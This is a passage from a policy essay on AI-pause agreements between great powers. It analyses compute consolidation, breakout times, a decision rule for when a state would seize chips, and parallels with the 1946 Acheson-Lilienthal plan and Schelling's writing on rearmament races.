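Great powers also worry about slower breaches, in which a rival secretly catches up over months of research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it that have both agreed to pause. If the follower secretly carries on, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, because it has less to copy as the gap closes, and the leader can still respond during that time. But in the model, computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so after two years the same secret advance would take 5.74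 months.

A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months from the start. Consolidation that leaves each power's chips where they are doesn't affect the follower's time, but Plan A does, because it narrows the gap between the American and Chinese chip stocks. Plan A gives both powers better monitoring but less time to react to what the monitors find.

Cheaper monitoring can make up for some of the lost time. In Gan's main example, the two countries can sustain the agreement until month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 32, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. Watching a few declared sites should cost less than watching many scattered ones, so consolidation probably helps. The dates depend on Gan's assumptions about what each country has to gain and lose, and aren't forecasts.

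### States without a facility

The first table understates how much consolidation lengthens breakout time for a non-host with few chips, because it leaves out renting. Under dispersed compute, a small state could rent 100,000 chips and finish Run A in 146 days if the cloud company didn't notice. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors from the United States and China would be present at the facility and have to approve in writing every training run above 10²² FLOP. Run A is 50,000 times that size, so a tenant could hardly get it past them. The state would have to rely on smuggled chips, and its breakout time would be about five years.

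It could instead leave the agreement, or never join, and build openly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses this case to decide how much notice a member should have to give before withdrawing. Suppose an outsider has acquired the chips for a run at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. To stay ahead, the members need to be free of the agreement before the outsider finishes building. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale should take 12 months, so Finke recommends a notice period of four months.

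That notice period is far too long if the state breaking out is a host. A small host with 10 million running chips would finish Run A about three and a half months before the other members' notice expired. By Finke's reasoning, those members would need to be free of their obligations within two weeks. An agreement could instead suspend their obligations towards a host as soon as that host shut out the inspectors.

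A longer breakout time matters little to a small non-host state, which was never likely to attempt a breakout. Its new dependence on other states may matter more. Once its larger groups of chips are in facilities abroad, it can use them only remotely, and it loses access if a host seizes the site or an attacker destroys it. It also has to rely on others to stop a breakout. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council can invite additional states to its debates and show them sensitive information, but the Council chooses which ones, and the United States and China can each block its decisions.

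Part of this dependence exists already. If an American company trained a dangerous model today, a small country might not know and could do nothing about it. Under consolidation, the country would at least find out, and it would have a right to complain if it had joined the agreement. But it would give up chips that could have run its own hospitals and ministries during a crisis. Whether that is a fair exchange depends mostly on whether the country trusts the two powers to act against each other, or against a host that one of them protects.

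A rival power without a facility gains more from the early warning because it can act on the information. In the first table, it learns of a host's seizure within a day, while the requisition of a private data centre might go unnoticed for 45 days. A recent attack suggests that such a state could also strike a small host quickly. On 1 March 2026, Iran used drones to damage three of Amazon's data centre facilities in the Middle East, in response to American-led strikes on its territory. According to Brookings, the attacks damaged the structures and cut off power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage.

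Iran did this without a modern air force, against sites owned by the largest US cloud company. It damaged the facilities but did not destroy them, and a host that had prepared for a breakout would defend its site better. Still, the worked example's one week for an attack seems longer than necessary against a small host within drone range, and its 20 days of deliberation seem harder to shorten. No host had seized any of the sites that Iran hit, and Brookings points out that no agreement with a host can guarantee the physical safety of the chips on its soil.

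## Whether a short breakout time tempts states to move first

How strongly a short breakout time tempts a government to move first depends on what it expects to gain and lose, and on what it expects its rivals to do. A government that could finish a forbidden training run before anyone stopped it might still prefer to keep the agreement, because the finished model might be worth little to it and a failed attempt could lead to war or the loss of its chips and trade. A government with poor odds of finishing might try anyway if it believed a rival was about to.

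### A rule for when to seize

Take a world in which everyone keeps the agreement, and give it a value of zero. Compared with that world, finishing a run first brings a state some gain, and being stopped brings some loss. A state that trusts its rivals should seize the chips if

**chance of finishing first × gain > chance of being stopped × loss**

Suppose the gain is 100 and the loss is 300. The expected gain and expected loss are then equal when the state has a 75 percent chance of finishing first, so it should seize only if its chance is higher.

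The response margin determines this chance. Nobody can know the margin exactly in advance, since machines may fail and foreign governments may argue for longer than expected. If the true margin is normally distributed around the estimate with a standard deviation of ten days, the state has an even chance of success at an estimated margin of zero, about a one in six chance at +10 days, and about a five in six chance at −10 days.

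Fear of a rival makes waiting less attractive. Suppose a state loses 500 if a rival finishes first. The expected loss from waiting is the chance that the rival seizes, times the chance that it then succeeds, times 500. For simplicity, both states have the same chance of success, and a state that moves first can't be overtaken. Seizing is better than waiting when the chance that the rival seizes is above the value in the last column of the table.

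| Estimated margin (days) | Chance of finishing first | Value of seizing | Rival's chance of seizing that tips the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 2% | −291 | None is high enough |
| +10 | 16% | −237 | None is high enough |
| +5 | 31% | −177 | None is high enough |
| 0 | 50% | −100 | 40% |
| −5 | 69% | −23 | 7% |
| −10 | 84% | +37 | The state seizes anyway |

With a margin above about +4 days, a state does better to wait even if it is certain that its rival will attempt a seizure, because the rival will probably fail. A state seizes even if it trusts everyone once the margin is below about −7 days. Between those margins, the choice depends on trust, and the trust needed to wait rises quickly as the margin falls. At a margin of zero, a state can tolerate a 40 percent chance of a rival's seizure, but at −5 days a 7 percent chance is enough to make it move first.

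This middle range widens when the margin is harder to estimate. With a standard deviation of 30 days instead of ten, it runs from about +13 to −20 days. Dependable monitoring and a rehearsed response would therefore calm governments even if the average response were no faster.

The gain and loss matter as much as the margin. The small host with 10 million seized chips had a margin of −12.5 days for Run A, which gives it an 89 percent chance of finishing. That is high enough to justify seizing the chips if the gain is 100. But published models can already do much of what a model from Run A could, so the gain may be smaller. If it is 10, the host needs a 97 percent chance and should keep the agreement. A nuclear power might have less to lose, because other states would hesitate to punish it. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 50, it needs only a 33 percent chance, so even a margin of +4 days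 might not deter it.

### Seizure in the plan of 1946

Governments first faced this problem with uranium and plutonium. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written by five consultants to the US State Department, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, the plants that enriched it and the reactors that made plutonium. Governments and companies would keep the safer work, such as research with small reactors.

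The consultants had started by looking for a way to make inspection work, but concluded that it couldn't be the main safeguard. Guarding a single enrichment plant of one type against diversion would have taken an estimated 300 inspectors. They also thought that mere suspicion of another nation's cheating would give a nation a strong reason to start a secret programme. Under their plan, anyone other than the Authority who opened a uranium mine would be in breach, whatever its purpose.

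The Authority's plants would still be on some nation's soil, and the consultants expected that a host might seize them. Their proposal, usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, relied on warning, delay and balance rather than guards, because a United Nations force at the plants could be "little more than a token" against the host's army.

The seizure would give the warning, since nobody could miss or misread it. The host would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. To keep that period long, the Authority would hold small stocks, mix its material with substances that made it unsuitable for bombs, and design its plants to be as little use as possible to a country that seized them. Its charter would also spread plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one nation seized those on its soil, the others could take over similar ones on theirs.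 The dangerous plants would therefore be divided among countries on strategic grounds, and each country could then choose a site to suit its economy.

Under the rule, balance reduces both the gain from a seizure and the harm from waiting, because others can catch up. If a rival's success means a loss of 100 for a state instead of 500, fear alone can lead it to seize only if its chance of success is above 60 percent, compared with 33 percent without balance.

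There was no balance in 1946, when the main atomic plants, at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, were all in the United States. The consultants admitted that other nations had no protection except America's peaceful intentions or secret programmes of their own. In its chapter on the transition, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured Americans that they would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down early, because the plants would still be on their soil. That also gave the Soviet Union reason to be wary. The United States presented a modified version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it and it was never adopted.

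MIRI's draft agreement would begin with a similar imbalance, since most of the chips would stay in the United States. Plan A is balanced, but in a different way from the 1946 consultants' proposal. The consultants wanted each power to have plants it could take over itself, so that the victim of a breach could catch up. Plan A instead puts each power's chips where its rival can reach them, which lets the victim stop the cheater.

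Catching up works only if breakout is slow. Suppose a second state seizes its own plants three weeks after the first, and both work at the same speed. If each needs a year, the second has done most of the work by the time the first finishes. If each needs 16 days, as the small host does for Run A, the first has its model before the second has begun. The warning may also achieve little. North Korea's seizure of its inspected plutonium was as clear a warning as the consultants could have wanted, but other states still failed to stop it.

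States may also worry less about a shared stock if they keep stocks of their own. A State Department paper from the 1950s judged that states would not depend heavily on the safeguards of a United Nations pool of nuclear material if they contributed only small amounts, because each could use its own stockpile against anyone who seized the pool. If they transferred most of their material, protecting the pool from seizure would matter much more. National chip reserves could reassure governments in the same way, but each government could also use its reserve to break out.

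### Schelling's race to rearm

In his 1962 essay "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", the economist Thomas Schelling examined what would happen if nations gave up all their weapons. He returned to the subject in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) excerpts at length. His starting point is that a disarmed nation can rearm. In September 1939 the United States had almost none of the munitions it would use in the Second World War, but this only delayed its part in the war.

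Schelling argued that if neither side had nuclear weapons, a difference in how quickly each could build them might decide a war. The side that expected to have a few dozen megatons first would expect to dominate the other. Nuclear plants would then become the most important targets, and an attacker could destroy them with ordinary explosives or sabotage.

Schelling thought the danger of war depended heavily on how much a state gained by moving first. In 1914 the continental powers could bring their armies to the border by rail within days, and each feared arriving second. Preparing to defend also looked the same as preparing to attack. If the powers had all been islands, an invader would have had to cross open water under fire, and a government in doubt could have waited with less risk.

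Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, applied this argument to a new campaign for abolition started by Henry Kissinger and other former American officials. He compared asking whether a country "has" the bomb to asking whether Switzerland has an army, when it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. A useful answer would show how many weapons the country could produce by what date. The United States needed about five years to build its first two bombs, but India in 2009 might have needed a few weeks or less.

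Governments would also keep back some fissile material. Enough plutonium for a bomb fits in a refrigerator's freezer, and Schelling thought a responsible government would make sure it had some in a crisis and assume that others did too. As war approached, all of them would hurry to rearm. The first to succeed might bomb its rivals' nuclear plants, or threaten to unless they let in its inspectors. Schelling concluded that "the urge to preempt would dominate", and preferred a world with fewer nuclear weapons to one with none. He thought this outcome might be avoided if all sides quickly agreed to build small arsenals together and keep the inspectors in place.

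The 1946 consultants and Schelling describe much the same process but reach opposite conclusions, mainly because they disagree about how much time and how many bombs a seizer would need. The consultants thought it would need at least a year and a substantial number of bombs. Schelling thought that a country with experience might need only weeks, and that the first few bombs would be enough.

Chips are closer to Schelling's case in speed, since a host with a million running chips might finish Run A in about two months. But they are harder to hide than plutonium, so a government can't assume that all its rivals have a useful hidden reserve. Monitors therefore have a better chance of easing suspicions about chips than about bomb material.

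Schelling also disliked plans to reduce alert levels by storing warheads centrally, away from their missiles, because if inspectors visit the storage sites, everyone knows where to aim. Declared data centres have the same weakness. A state that breaks out can use its own chips and destroy its rivals' registered ones, so they can't catch up. Davidson of Forethought expects a cheater to prepare to attack the other side's data centres as soon as the other side discovers its secret project.

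Fear of such an attack could set off a false alarm, because a host that expected an air strike would want to move chips out of its declared sites, as would a host planning a covert project. Schelling's later essay describes two ways to keep such precautions from causing panic. They can be so discreet that nobody notices them, or so conspicuous that rivals can tell when nobody is taking them. Resident inspectors provide the second kind of reassurance because they can report that the chips are still in their racks. An agreement could strengthen this reassurance by forbidding even emergency transfers unless inspectors travel with the chips.

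### Whether a head start decides the outcome

Alex Bollfrass (2009), who was working on a Stimson Center project to clear the way for nuclear abolition, replied to Schelling in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that a handful of bombs can't rule the world. Nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but he thought wars end when armies are beaten. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the South gave up only when its armies were surrounded. Powers that had agreed to abolish their nuclear weapons would already have accepted this, so they would feel less need to rush.

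Bollfrass also expected that such powers would have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. A government might well have plans to rearm, but it would weigh the consequences first. He thought the United States and Russia would never have disarmed without better relations and a more stable security system in Europe, and that these conditions would keep a crisis from escalating.

The point about enforcement is the strongest of these. A swift response makes the margin positive, and in the example above a margin of only five days makes waiting the better choice even for a state that fully expects its rival to cheat. The point about good relations is weaker, since governments change after they sign agreements. The United States, for example, withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal within three years of agreeing to it.

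Harald Müller objected more generally that Schelling draws lessons from the past too confidently and frames the evidence in a way that favours deterrence. His warning is fair, since nobody has ever observed a race to rearm in a disarmed world. But it applies equally to confident forecasts that such a world would be calm, and to any forecast about AI.

Whether Bollfrass's first argument applies to AI depends on what the leader can do with its lead. Suppose one state finishes a dangerous model 21 days before its rival. If the model only makes the leader's companies more productive, the lead will matter little, because the rival will have something similar three weeks later. But the model might also speed up the leader's research. If it triples the pace, the leader does 63 days' worth of ordinary research before the rival finishes. If it makes research a hundred times faster, the leader does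 almost six years' worth, and might use the results to keep the rival from finishing at all. A few bombs don't help a country design better bombs, so on this point Schelling's argument could fit advanced AI better than it fits nuclear weapons.

### Denial and reciprocal fear

MIRI's case for consolidation rests on deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attempt by making it likely to fail. If each party's chips are in a few known buildings that others can easily disable, a government considering a breakout should expect to lose its chips before they produce anything useful. It also has less reason to fear that another government's breakout would succeed.

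Scher and colleagues also count on leaders to see little to gain. They want a coalition of governments that are deeply worried about superintelligence, which they think would plausibly cause human extinction however cautious its builder was. A leader who agrees would expect finishing first to do harm, and so would not want to seize the chips however large a lead they offered. Such a leader would still fear a rival's project, but would have reason to attack it rather than race it. The draft's low training ceiling and its ban on research also limit what a host could gain quickly.

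Davidson considers a world with far more chips, in which a single secret project could reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A government that fears such a project is tempted to start its own first to avoid being overpowered. Even if others could easily destroy the chips, they can't respond to a run they haven't noticed. Davidson thinks reliable detection would be especially hard if a cheater could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring. He proposes safeguards that would make AI systems everywhere refuse such work.

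The number of possible cheaters also matters. If each of two other projects independently has a 5 percent chance of breaking out over some period, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent. With ten such projects it is 40 percent, the level at which a state with a margin of zero should move first. A pause could therefore become unstable as chips and know-how spread, even if no government became less trustworthy.

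Davidson differs from the consultants of 1946 on balance between the powers. Plan A would bring China closer to the United States in chips and algorithms, and he worries that this would make China much more likely to win a race if the deal collapsed. He would like a version that does more to preserve the American lead. Whether balance makes states safer again depends on time. If a state that starts second can catch up, balance removes much of the reason to go first. If the first to finish wins within a week, balance mainly adds a second government with a realistic chance of winning.

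MIRI's argument is right if other states would notice a breakout and could disable the chips before the dangerous work is done, and if leaders either fear superintelligence or expect little from a short lead. This seems more likely in the early years of an agreement that limits both research and the number of chips. Davidson's argument is right if a project can stay secret until it is nearly finished and a lead of days is decisive. Those conditions become more likely as the number of chips grows, and consolidation alone does not prevent that growth.

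How chips are disabled also affects the temptation to strike first. A state that bombs its rival's data centres keeps its own until the rival bombs back, which could take weeks or never happen. If each side's chips need regular permission messages from the other, a state that stops sending them can expect its rival to do the same within a day or so, without anyone having to launch an attack. It gains an advantage only if it has other chips to fall back on. Remote locks can therefore let a state disable its rival's chips without giving it much reward for doing so first.

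The period before the locks are fitted could be dangerous. A government that thinks a seizure would probably succeed may still put it off if it could do the same next year. If it learns that engineers will fit locks to its chips in six months, it has to choose between acting before then and giving up the option. Fitting locks first at the sites with the shortest breakout times would reduce this risk, as would keeping extra inspectors there until the work was finished.
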